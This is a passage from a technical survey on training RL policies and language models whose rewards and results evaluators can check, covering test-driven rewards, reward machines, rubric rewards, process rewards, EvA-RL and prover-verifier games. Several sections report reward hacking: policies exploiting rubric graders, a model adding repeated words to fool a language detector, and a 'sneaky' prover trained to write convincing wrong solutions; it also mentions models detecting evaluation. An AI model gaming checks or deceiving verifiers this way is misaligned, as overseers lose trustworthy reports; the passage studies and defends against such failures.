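4. If that does not separate them, the indicative tests decide, starting with the metric that training has improved least.
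5. If the runs are still level, they tie.

For example, a run that is upright and tall but slow beats one that is upright and fast but too low if robots have passed the height test less often than the speed test. A network then learns to give winning runs higher returns. It takes the indicative results as input and models the probability that run A beats run B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

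Another network divides each run's return among its individual steps, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on these rewards.

Yu and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy optimisation, a form of policy training, moves the policy closer to its goal if the return never decreases as a run gets closer to the set of runs that pass everything. They do not prove that their comparison order measures this closeness, and they list as a limitation that the order is a rule of thumb.

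In experiments on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, the method matched or beat the handcrafted rewards. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives these averages for Walker-Run, where SAC is the standard algorithm trained on the handcrafted reward and ES and GN are two variants of the test-driven method:

| Metric | Target | SAC | ES | GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
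| Height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

The handcrafted reward produced a robot that was more upright than necessary but too low. The test-driven robots met both posture requirements, and the ES variant lost almost no speed. No method reached the target speed on this task or the two other running tasks. On Cheetah-Run, where the target is 10, SAC reached 9.44 and the GN variant 9.88. These figures come from ten test runs of the best policy found in training, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

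The tests also have drawbacks. Learning was slower at first because the algorithm had to learn the reward as well as the policy, and the robot's posture and speed fluctuated more within a run. With a different training algorithm, PPO, the method fell well short of the handcrafted reward on some tasks. The thresholds also involve trade-offs. With a target speed of 8, raising the uprightness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the speed achieved from 7.34 to 5.55.

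The evaluator gets a list of passed and failed requirements for every run. But the learned reward is a neural network that nobody can read, and the tests cover only what the designer thought to measure. A robot could pass all three tests while swinging its arms dangerously. Yu and colleagues measured task performance, not whether people evaluated the robots faster or more accurately.

### Reward machines

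A reward machine is a reward function written so that a person can read it. Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018 for tasks where the order of events matters. The designer writes the task as a finite-state machine, which is a list of stages and the events that move the system between them. The designer then attaches a reward to each move.

Suppose a warehouse robot must pick up a parcel, scan it and put it on a shelf:

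| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Pick up | Carrying, unscanned | 0 |
| Carrying, unscanned | Scan | Carrying, scanned | 0 |
| Carrying, unscanned | Shelve | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying, scanned | Shelve | Done | 1 |

The log "pick up, scan, shelve" earns 1, and "pick up, shelve" earns 0. An evaluator can follow any log through the table and see where a run went wrong. The policy receives the current stage along with the robot's sensor readings. Without the stage, the policy might receive the same input at the shelf whether or not the robot had scanned the parcel it was holding.

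A designer can also look for loopholes before training. Suppose someone adds a reward of 0.2 for each scan to speed up learning, and also lets the robot put a scanned parcel down and start again. The robot could then pick up, scan and put down the same parcel forever, gaining 0.2 each time, much as OpenAI's racing boat circled its lagoon. This fault appears in the table as a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero.

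All this depends on a detector that recognises the events. If the scanner beeps without reading the label, the machine records a scan that did not happen. The table also omits what the robot does between events, such as how hard it brakes near people.

### Rubrics for open-ended text

A medical explanation or an essay has no reference answer to match, but a reader can often list what a good one should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each criterion. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether the response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

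$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Answer matching is the special case with a single criterion.

The scheme gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. For a question about storing cooked rice, the rubric might require the response to say that the rice should be refrigerated promptly (essential), say that it should be reheated until steaming (important), give a storage time (optional), and avoid claiming that reheating makes spoiled rice safe (pitfall). A response that only fails to mention reheating until steaming scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, and a reader can see why it lost marks.

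Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually from a reference answer, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The rubric-trained model scored 35.9%. A model whose grader gave a simple mark out of ten scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader also saw a reference answer. Training on rubrics written without reference answers gave a score of only 32.0%.

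The best results came from showing the grader the whole rubric and asking it for one overall mark. This did better than the weighted sum, but it hides how much each criterion counted, which loses some of the readability that makes rubrics attractive. The HealthBench gains call for some caution because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded responses during training and in the final evaluation. A policy that had learned how to get high marks from this grader would have scored well on both. The rubric-trained model did also improve on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms, so it had not learned only how to get high marks from the grader.

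Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a model against one grader and evaluating it with a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

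Strong and weak graders made similar mistakes. The most common, at about a third of the cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Graders also credited claims that the response only implied, and accepted text that was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. Designers can reduce the most common mistake by splitting multi-part criteria, although this makes the rubric longer.

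Using a better grader did not prevent the model from improving on the rubric while getting worse in other ways. After the model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the three panel models preferred its response on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

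Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check truth or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead, and the model trained on these rubrics learned to write long answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational and comes from one training run per setting, and all the judges were language models.

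Researchers have started to build tools for studying and reducing these failures. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to see when a policy begins to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such experiment, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) presents a method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, which makes it harder to tailor responses to a fixed list. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and a stronger one rejects. The method in *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

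Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no extra grader. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without it. If training is teaching the model what the rubric describes, this gap should shrink. In their runs, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

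### Rewarding steps or results

The rewards above are mostly outcome rewards, which score only the result. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, usually with a learned model. Process rewards appeal to evaluators because they show where a solution went wrong and do not reward bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. An overseer can also reward steps by approving them before seeing their results, which is one way to prevent reward hacking.

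Early results for feedback on steps were encouraging. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with feedback on final answers, using school mathematics problems. Final answers were about equally accurate under both, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on people's labels for individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to competition problems. The choice was right about 78% of the time with the step-trained model and 72% with the other.

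But choosing among finished solutions is a milder test than training against a reward model, because the model that writes the solutions does not adapt to the one that scores them. The training results that Gupta and Joshi collected are much less favourable. In one study, 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, so much of the gain came from wording. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics when a process reward model scored its responses during training. A process reward model trained in advance also becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

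As of 2026, the evidence favours using outcome checks as the main reward wherever a reliable check exists, with step scores as a supplement. One method uses a process reward model only when every response to a question is wrong and outcome rewards therefore give GRPO no training signal. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the process reward model supplied the whole reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that instead uses rubrics, adding criteria that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer check would accept. These criteria still need a grader, which can make the same errors as other rubric graders.

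### Tasks without a checker

Some tasks have a good reference answer but no program that can compare a response with it. Written proofs are an example, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reward the model's reasoning for making the reference answer more likely. For a question $x$, reasoning $c$ and reference answer $a^*$, the reward is

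$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c),$$

the log of the probability that the model would write the reference answer after that reasoning. Suppose one attempt gives the reference a probability of 0.20 and another gives it 0.05. The rewards are −1.61 and −3.00, so training reinforces the first line of reasoning and weakens the second. A further term trains the model to write the reference answer itself.

Tang and colleagues report that this works as well as a verifiable reward on mathematics with short answers. On proofs, it beat ordinary training on the reference texts, but they measured success by the probability the model gave to the reference proofs. Someone would still have to read the model's own proofs to check whether they were right. The reward also gives little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct proof unlike the reference. For short answers, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found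 that a related, probability-based reward separated good answers from bad with an AUC of about 0.90, against 0.61 for a rule-based checker on the same general questions.

When there is no reference answer either, a model can use its own majority answer as the reference. This works well at first. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and so correctly received no reward. Over longer training, the model may become more confident in its common mistakes. In another run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over about 260 steps, even as the reward kept rising. A little outside checking helps a lot. When a majority answer was accepted only if Lean could verify a proof of it, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared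 with 35.56 for training on true answers.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason at length before answering everyday requests, as in training with verifiable rewards, but scored the responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their best model averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for a model trained the same way without the reasoning. The method applies to almost any request, but the reward is a single preference score, so an evaluator cannot tell which qualities of the response led to it.

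### Readable rewards and unreadable behaviour

Even when anyone can read the reward, training can produce behaviour that is hard to follow. The reward limits which results score well, but many different behaviours may produce those results. Even a perfect answer checker gives the same score to a clear derivation and a page of private shorthand that ends in the same number.

A simple rule can also lead to behaviour that its author did not foresee. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected correct answers whenever a language detector classified the response as English. Both models they trained still learned arithmetic. One answered in Chinese, while the other kept writing in English but added strings of repeated words that caused the detector to misclassify its responses and made them harder to read.

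## Training a policy whose performance can be predicted from a short test

A readable reward lets an evaluator check what a single run achieved, but not how well the policy will do on average over future runs. Estimates from old data are often unreliable on long tasks, so Deshmukh and colleagues changed the policy as well as the estimator. Their method, evaluation-aware reinforcement learning (EvA-RL), trains a policy so that an evaluator can predict its returns from a few short test runs.

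### Estimating a policy's value from old data

In off-policy evaluation, the behaviour policy produced the logs, and the target policy is the one to evaluate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two families of methods.

Regression methods fit a model to the data and use it to compute the target policy's value. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), for example, learns to predict the return that follows each action in each state. The estimates have low variance (they change little from one dataset to the next), but they are biased if the chosen type of model cannot represent the environment, and one usually cannot tell from the data how large the bias is.

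Importance sampling avoids this bias, but its variance can be very high. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, while the target policy always picks the same action in a given state. Each matching action doubles a run's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. On a ten-step task, only about one run in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024. On a 20-step task, it is about one run in a million. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this exponential growth the "curse of horizon". The survey points out that a moderately large log of random actions should contain enough information to evaluate any policy in a simple environment, so the problem in such cases is the estimator.

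A step-wise version, per-decision importance sampling (PDIS), weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\,r_t.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho_{1:t}$ is the product of the probability ratios for the first $t$ actions. The weights are now moderate for early rewards but still extreme for late ones.

The method works only if the logs contain the target policy's actions. This condition is coverage, which *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls weak positivity. Even if each action has some coverage, the overlap between whole runs shrinks exponentially as the runs get longer.

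The doubly robust (DR) estimator combines the two families. For a task with a single step, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is a fitted model's prediction of the reward and $\hat V(s)$ is the value this model gives the target policy. Suppose a car has to make one decision. The old policy braked half of the time, and the new one always brakes. Braking earns 10, but the model predicts 9. The ratio $\rho$ is 2 for runs with braking and 0 for the rest, so importance sampling gives estimates of 20 and 0. The doubly robust estimator gives 9 + 2 × (10 − 9) = 11 and 9 + 0 = 9. Both methods give the correct average of 10, but the doubly robust estimates are only 1 away from it instead of 10.

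Jiang and Li extended this estimator to long tasks by applying the correction at each step. It remains unbiased as long as the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and the model was fitted on separate data. A good model reduces the variance that comes from the choice of actions, but randomness in the environment can still make the estimate noisy. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) improves on their method by fitting the model to minimise the estimator's variance.

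Improving the estimator can reduce variance only so far. Jiang and Li proved that in some settings the doubly robust estimator already has the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can achieve. In those settings, the remaining options are to collect more data, make assumptions that may be wrong, or start with a policy that is easier to evaluate.

### Adding the prediction error to the objective

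EvA-RL uses an assessment environment, a test setting that is small or takes few resources to run and whose results help to predict performance in deployment. The policy runs for a few steps from each of several fixed starting states. A predictor uses the returns from these runs to estimate the policy's value from any state in the deployment environment. The two environments can differ, but every action available in the test must also exist in deployment, and the policy must be able to accept states from both as input.

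The simplest predictor that Deshmukh and colleagues analyse averages the test results, weighting each by how similar its test state is to the state in question. If two tests return 10 and 4, and the state is three times as similar to the first test state as to the second, the predicted value is (3 × 10 + 4)/4 = 8.5.

The training objective subtracts the squared prediction error from the policy's value:

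$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[V_\pi(s)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[(V_\pi(s)-\hat V(s))^2\big].$$

The evaluability coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on prediction errors. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the drift penalty for language models. Because the prediction depends on the test runs, training can reduce the penalty by changing the policy's behaviour in deployment, in the test or in both.

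Suppose one policy has a return of 10 and a predicted return of 7, while another has a return of 8 that is predicted exactly. Their scores are $10 - 9\beta$ and 8, so the first policy scores higher only if $\beta$ is below 2/9, or about 0.22. With $\beta = 0.5$, training would favour the second policy, which has 2 points less return but no prediction error.

If the predictor is fixed, raising $\beta$ can never increase the return or the error of the best policy. To see why, let $J_1$ and $E_1$ be the return and squared error of the best policy at $\beta_1$, and $J_2$ and $E_2$ those of the best policy at a larger value, $\beta_2$. Since each policy is the best at its own coefficient,

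$$J_1-\beta_1E_1 \ge J_2-\beta_1E_2 \quad\text{and}\quad J_2-\beta_2E_2 \ge J_1-\beta_2E_1.$$

Adding the inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(E_1-E_2)\ge 0$, so $E_2\le E_1$. The first inequality then gives $J_1-J_2\ge\beta_1(E_1-E_2)\ge 0$, so $J_2\le J_1$.

The second inequality also gives $J_1-J_2\le\beta_2(E_1-E_2)$. The return lost for each unit of squared error removed therefore lies between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so the designer can treat $\beta$ as an exchange rate. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies returns by 10 but squared errors by 100, so $\beta$ has to be ten times smaller to produce the same policy. Because of this dependence on reward scale, a coefficient that works on one task may be far too strong or too weak on another.

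Deshmukh and colleagues checked the result on random environments with five states and two actions per state. They ran 1,000 trials for each value of $\beta$, and neither the average return nor the average error increased as $\beta$ rose.

A designer who has fixed a maximum error could instead maximise the return subject to that limit. The two approaches may lead to different policies. Suppose the earlier example also includes a policy with a return of 8.5 and a squared error of 6. If the limit is 6.5, this policy has the highest return allowed, but no value of $\beta$ selects it. It beats the policy with a return of 10 only when $\beta$ is above 0.5, and it beats the policy with a return of 8 only when $\beta$ is below about 0.08.

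### Training the predictor alongside the policy

If the predictor is fixed, the policy can reduce the penalty only by moving towards behaviour that the predictor already predicts accurately, even if other behaviour would earn more reward. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore train the predictor together with the policy.

The predictor is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its input is a sequence containing each test's starting state and return, plus the state whose value it should predict, so five tests give 11 items. The network can learn relationships more complicated than a weighted average, for example that policies with excellent results in one test tend to do badly in a different part of the environment.

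Each round of training has these steps:

1. The current policy runs in both the assessment and the deployment environment.
2. The algorithm stores the deployment returns together with the test results, and keeps only data from recent policies.
3. It updates the predictor to reduce its squared error on the stored data.
4. It updates the policy on the evaluation-aware objective, using the new predictor.

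During a warm-up period, the algorithm skips the predictor update and trains the policy on reward alone. It collects data first so that an untrained predictor's mistakes do not influence the policy.

In the main experiments, the stored data hold at most five updates' worth of deployment steps, so they cover only a short stretch of training. This keeps the predictor close to the current policy but brings back a kind of coverage problem. The predictor has learned how test results relate to deployment results for a handful of similar policies, and that relationship may change if someone later retrains the policy or adapts it to a new task.

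Language-model evaluators also work better when they are updated as the policy changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training a rubric-writing model and training a policy. Training the rubric writer on the current policy's responses helped more than continuing to train it on the original policy's responses, and the latter could make it worse. The experiment concerns the quality of judgments about text, so it supports updating evaluators but not the claim that EvA-RL makes returns easier to predict.

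### Results on games and simulated robots

Deshmukh and colleagues tested EvA-RL on three simplified Atari games (Asterix, Freeway and SpaceInvaders) and three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant). They compared it with policies trained by advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, and repeated the main comparisons with 20 random seeds.

The assessment environment had the same rules and rewards as deployment. The researchers chose five starting states from those an ordinary A2C policy had visited. For example, in Freeway, the agent controls a chicken crossing a road, and one test begins when the road is briefly clear. Each test lasted 10 steps in the games, where full runs lasted 200, and 25 steps for the robots, where full runs lasted 1,000. The tests added few steps to training, since each policy update used 50 test steps and 6,400 deployment steps in the games, or 125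 and 20,480 for the robots.

To test the trade-off between return and evaluation error, the researchers trained a predictor on all the policies from an ordinary run of 10 million steps. They then froze it and trained new policies with different values of $\beta$. In all three games, a larger $\beta$ reduced both the error and the return, as the theory predicts. When they instead kept training the predictor, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and the error generally remained low.

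They next compared the co-trained predictor with four standard estimators (FQE, PDIS, the doubly robust estimator and whole-run importance sampling) on the same EvA-RL policies. All five had the same deployment data, and the co-trained predictor had the lowest mean absolute error in all three games. However, it had two advantages. It also had the test results, which the standard estimators could not use because the tests were short and undiscounted, and the policies had been trained to suit it.

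For the robots, the researchers compared complete procedures: ordinary training followed by a standard estimator, and EvA-RL with its own predictor. They used $\beta = 0.0005$ and left out whole-run importance sampling. The table gives mean absolute errors with standard errors, and its last row gives the EvA-RL policy's return divided by that of the ordinarily trained policy.

| Procedure | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
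|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, FQE | 29.19 ± 4.76 | 62.22 ± 3.49 | 46.58 ± 5.94 |
| Ordinary training, PDIS | 5.28 ± 0.66 | 37.33 ± 8.12 | 28.38 ± 5.48 |
| Ordinary training, DR | 7.29 ± 1.94 | 35.30 ± 2.87 | 15.80 ± 5.74 |
| EvA-RL, co-trained predictor | 4.18 ± 0.49 | 13.90 ± 0.26 | 16.47 ± 6.61 |
| Relative return | 1.052 ± 0.005 | 1.000 ± 0.001 | 0.999 ± 0.004 |

The improvement over the best standard estimator was clear only on Reacher, where the error was about 60% lower. On HalfCheetah, the difference of 1.10 was only about 1.3 times its standard error. On Ant, the doubly robust estimator had a slightly lower error, but the difference was within the noise.

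Comparing EvA-RL with whichever standard estimator did best on each robot is a demanding test, because an evaluator who doesn't know the true values can't tell which estimator to choose. PDIS was the best standard estimator on HalfCheetah but had nearly twice the doubly robust estimator's error on Ant. EvA-RL was the best or close to the best on all three robots, with no measurable loss of return. This consistency is stronger evidence for the method than its small lead on HalfCheetah.

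### Did the policy become easier to evaluate?

Both the policy and the estimator differ in these comparisons, so a lower error does not prove that the policy became easier to evaluate. The predictor may just be better than the standard estimators.

A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Here an agent had to cross a square containing two obstacles, and received more reward the closer it was to the goal. The assessment environment had no obstacles, and the agent's steps were twice as long. Each assessment consisted of three steps from each of four starting states. With 30 seeds and $\beta = 0.05$, the mean absolute errors were as follows:

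| Estimator | Ordinary policy | EvA-RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 4.03 ± 0.29 | 4.13 ± 0.27 |
| PDIS | 2.11 ± 0.06 | 1.97 ± 0.07 |
| DR | 2.31 ± 0.02 | 2.21 ± 0.02 |
| Co-trained predictor | not reported | 1.65 ± 0.18 |

The co-trained predictor worked even though the test differed from deployment. The average return fell only from −4.61 to −4.78, well within the noise. Changing the policy alone had little effect on the estimation error, which fell by 0.14 for PDIS and 0.10 for the doubly robust estimator but rose by 0.10 for FQE. Switching from PDIS to the co-trained predictor on the EvA-RL policy reduced the error by another 0.32. On these figures, the predictor accounted for about 70% of the total improvement over PDIS.

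This calculation may underestimate the policy's contribution, since EvA-RL makes policies predictable from assessment runs rather than from reweighted logs. To measure that contribution directly, researchers would need to train the same predictor on the same kinds of data for an ordinary policy with $\beta = 0$ and compare the errors. The published navigation and robot results do not include this comparison.

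The size of the penalty on the robots also suggests that prediction accuracy came mostly from the predictor, rather than from the penalty making the policy more predictable. If the prediction is held fixed, raising a state's value by a small amount changes the objective by $1 - 2\beta(V-\hat V)$ times that amount. With $\beta = 0.0005$ and HalfCheetah's average error of 4.18, the penalty changes this incentive by only 0.4%. At the average errors on Reacher and Ant, it changes the incentive by about 1.5%. Errors may have been larger earlier in training, when the penalty could have had more influence. HalfCheetah's 5% higher return indicates that the penalty changed training in some way, but a higher return is not evidence of greater predictability.

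The same reasoning helps explain why co-training reduces return so little. As the predictor becomes more accurate, the penalty approaches zero and the objective approaches the ordinary one. A designer who sees no loss of return should therefore check whether the penalty is still affecting the policy. If it isn't, training an ordinary policy and a good predictor separately might work just as well.

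### Noisy returns and cautious policies

The objective uses a policy's true value, but training supplies only sampled returns. If the algorithm computes the penalty by comparing a sampled return $G$ with the prediction, it also penalises variance, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-\hat V)^2\big] = (V-\hat V)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(G).$$

Suppose one policy always earns 8, while another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. The risky policy has a mean return of 10 and a variance of 100. If the predictor gives both policies' mean returns exactly, the risky policy always scores higher under the intended objective. With sampled returns, the risky policy's score is $10 - 100\beta$, so the safe policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is above 0.02.

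Some designers would welcome this caution, since consistent results also make it easier to evaluate a policy by running it. But caution is a separate goal from accurate prediction, and it can make a policy less likely to enter parts of the environment where luck matters, even when the average reward there is higher. Averaging several runs from the same state would reduce this effect but require more computation. Using two independent returns from the same state would remove it, because the expected value of $(G_1-\hat V)(G_2-\hat V)$ is $(V-\hat V)^2$ when the prediction does not depend on either return.

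### An error in the supporting theory

Deshmukh and colleagues also try to derive an upper limit on the return for a given evaluation error. They use the weighted-average predictor and relax the problem by treating the states' values as free numbers, without requiring that any real policy could produce them. Writing the values as a vector $V$ and the squared error as $V^\top QV$, they give the maximum return for an error of at most $\epsilon^2$ as

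$$\epsilon\sqrt{\mu^\top Q^\dagger\mu},$$

where $Q^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Q$, a generalised form of matrix inverse.

This formula is valid only if $\mu$ lies in the range of $Q$, which is not the case for their predictor. Adding 1 to every state's value also adds 1 to every weighted average, so the errors stay the same while the return rises by 1. Repeating this raises the return without limit, so the relaxed problem has no finite maximum.

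Suppose, for example, that there are two equally likely starting states, the test covers only one, and the predictor assigns the result to both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that earns 1 per step from either state has a value of 10 in both, so its return is 10 and the prediction is exactly right. But the formula gives a maximum return of 0 for every error limit.

The same problem undermines the paper's proof that the relaxed objective has many optimal value functions. The proof relies on solutions to $QV = \mu/(2\beta)$. The entries on the left sum to 0, because adding a constant to every value does not affect the error, but those on the right sum to $1/(2\beta)$, so no solution exists.

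Real policies with bounded rewards and discounting have bounded values, so the actual training objective does not have this problem. The proof that a larger $\beta$ cannot raise the return or the error also holds, because it does not use the relaxation. Several value functions can still be optimal. In the earlier example with returns of 10 and 8, both policies score 8 when $\beta = 2/9$. Designers should still not use the formula to estimate how much return they will lose by limiting the error.

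### Using short tests in practice

The experimental conditions favoured short tests, because assessment and deployment had the same dynamics in the games and robot tasks and only moderately different dynamics in the navigation task. A short test also needs to produce informative returns. The warehouse robot that earns its only reward when it shelves a scanned parcel would get 0 in any test that ended before then, however well it was working. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest giving the predictor whole test runs instead of only their returns, which could help here. They also chose the starting states and warm-up length by hand, and propose using systematic procedures instead.

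A more basic difficulty is that EvA-RL runs each new policy in the deployment environment throughout training, which can be dangerous or expensive. A developer could train both networks in a detailed simulator and then run the short tests on a real robot. But the predictor would have learned to predict results in the simulator, so its estimates for the real robot would be only as good as the simulator.

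Deshmukh and colleagues propose short assessments as a possible basis for certifying policies for deployment. Certification would need a limit on the likely error for the particular policy, whereas their predictor gives a single estimate and their experiments report average errors. Direct testing can provide such a limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li apply to the doubly robust estimator, the average of $n$ independent results within a range of width $b$ differs from the true mean by at most

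$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If returns lie between 0 and 10, then 100 runs of the policy give an average within 1.36 of its true value with 95% confidence. The bound is usually pessimistic, but it does not depend on a neural network's ability to generalise from earlier policies.

The return term in the objective discourages predictable but bad policies, such as a robot that never moves and always earns 0. It does so only to the extent that the reward measures what the designer wants. With the CoastRunners reward, EvA-RL could produce a boat that never finishes the race but has a high score that is easy to predict. EvA-RL also does not address evaluation awareness, a separate problem with a similar name. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* describes models that detect they are being tested and behave differently.

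## Training written solutions that a weaker checker can judge

Someone deciding whether a particular proof or program is right needs a solution they can follow, and an accurate forecast of the policy's average return does not help them. Prover-verifier games train a strong model, the prover, to write such solutions, while a weaker model, the verifier, learns to judge them. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended them to worked solutions in school mathematics.

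### Rewarding only correct answers

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave solutions to 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. About half of the solutions each contractor saw were correct, so approving everything would score about 50%. The contractors reliably told right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, which resembled human-written mathematics. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they were slower on the trained model's solutions and made nearly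 twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The researchers collected 15,983 judgments, after dropping four contractors who did no better than chance. Because of the time limit, some of the decline may be due to the solutions' length rather than their obscurity, and a reader given ten minutes might have done better.

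### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it and its verifier meet two conditions. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover trained to deceive it. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. For a helpful prover $h$, the conditions are

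$$c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1 \quad\text{for every problem } x,$$

$$c(x,z)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,z)=0 \quad\text{for every } z \text{ that a prover of the same kind can write.}$$

A verifier must be both sound, which rules out accepting everything, and complete, which rules out rejecting everything. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so in practice researchers look for verifiers that accept most correct solutions and few deceptive ones.

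Kirchner and colleagues prove that the conditions hold exactly when the game between the two models is in equilibrium, with the verifier committing to a strategy and the prover responding to it. But the proof allows any verifier, including one that has every correct answer and ignores the reasoning. That verifier would be complete and sound even if the prover wrote meaningless text followed by the right answer, so the theorem does not guarantee readable solutions. If training produces them, it is because the verifier is too weak to solve the problems without the prover's explanation.

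### One round of training

The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. Each round then goes as follows:

1. They collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct. In the opening round these come from the starting model. Later rounds mix in solutions from earlier provers.
2. They train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
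3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover. The prompt assigns it a helpful role half of the time and a sneaky role the other half. A helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing to the verifier, a sneaky one for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
4. The new prover's solutions go into the next round's data.

The verifier learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. If it gives the correct solution a score of 2 and the incorrect one a score of 0, the training formula converts these scores into an 88% probability that the correct one is better, and training then increases that probability.

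Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the next round's data includes examples of it labelled as wrong, so the sneaky prover has to find another trick. OpenAI's published samples illustrate how the tricks develop. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made her father 75.

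### Putting convincingness first

The researchers compared two main rewards for the prover. The correctness-gated reward equals the verifier's score if the solution fits the assigned role, and −2 if it does not. The signed relative reward depends on how the solution's score compares with the batch average. A solution that scores at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it fits the role. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it fits the role, and the negative of that difference if it does not.

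Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to the same problem, and their average score is 0:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Correctness-gated reward | Signed relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
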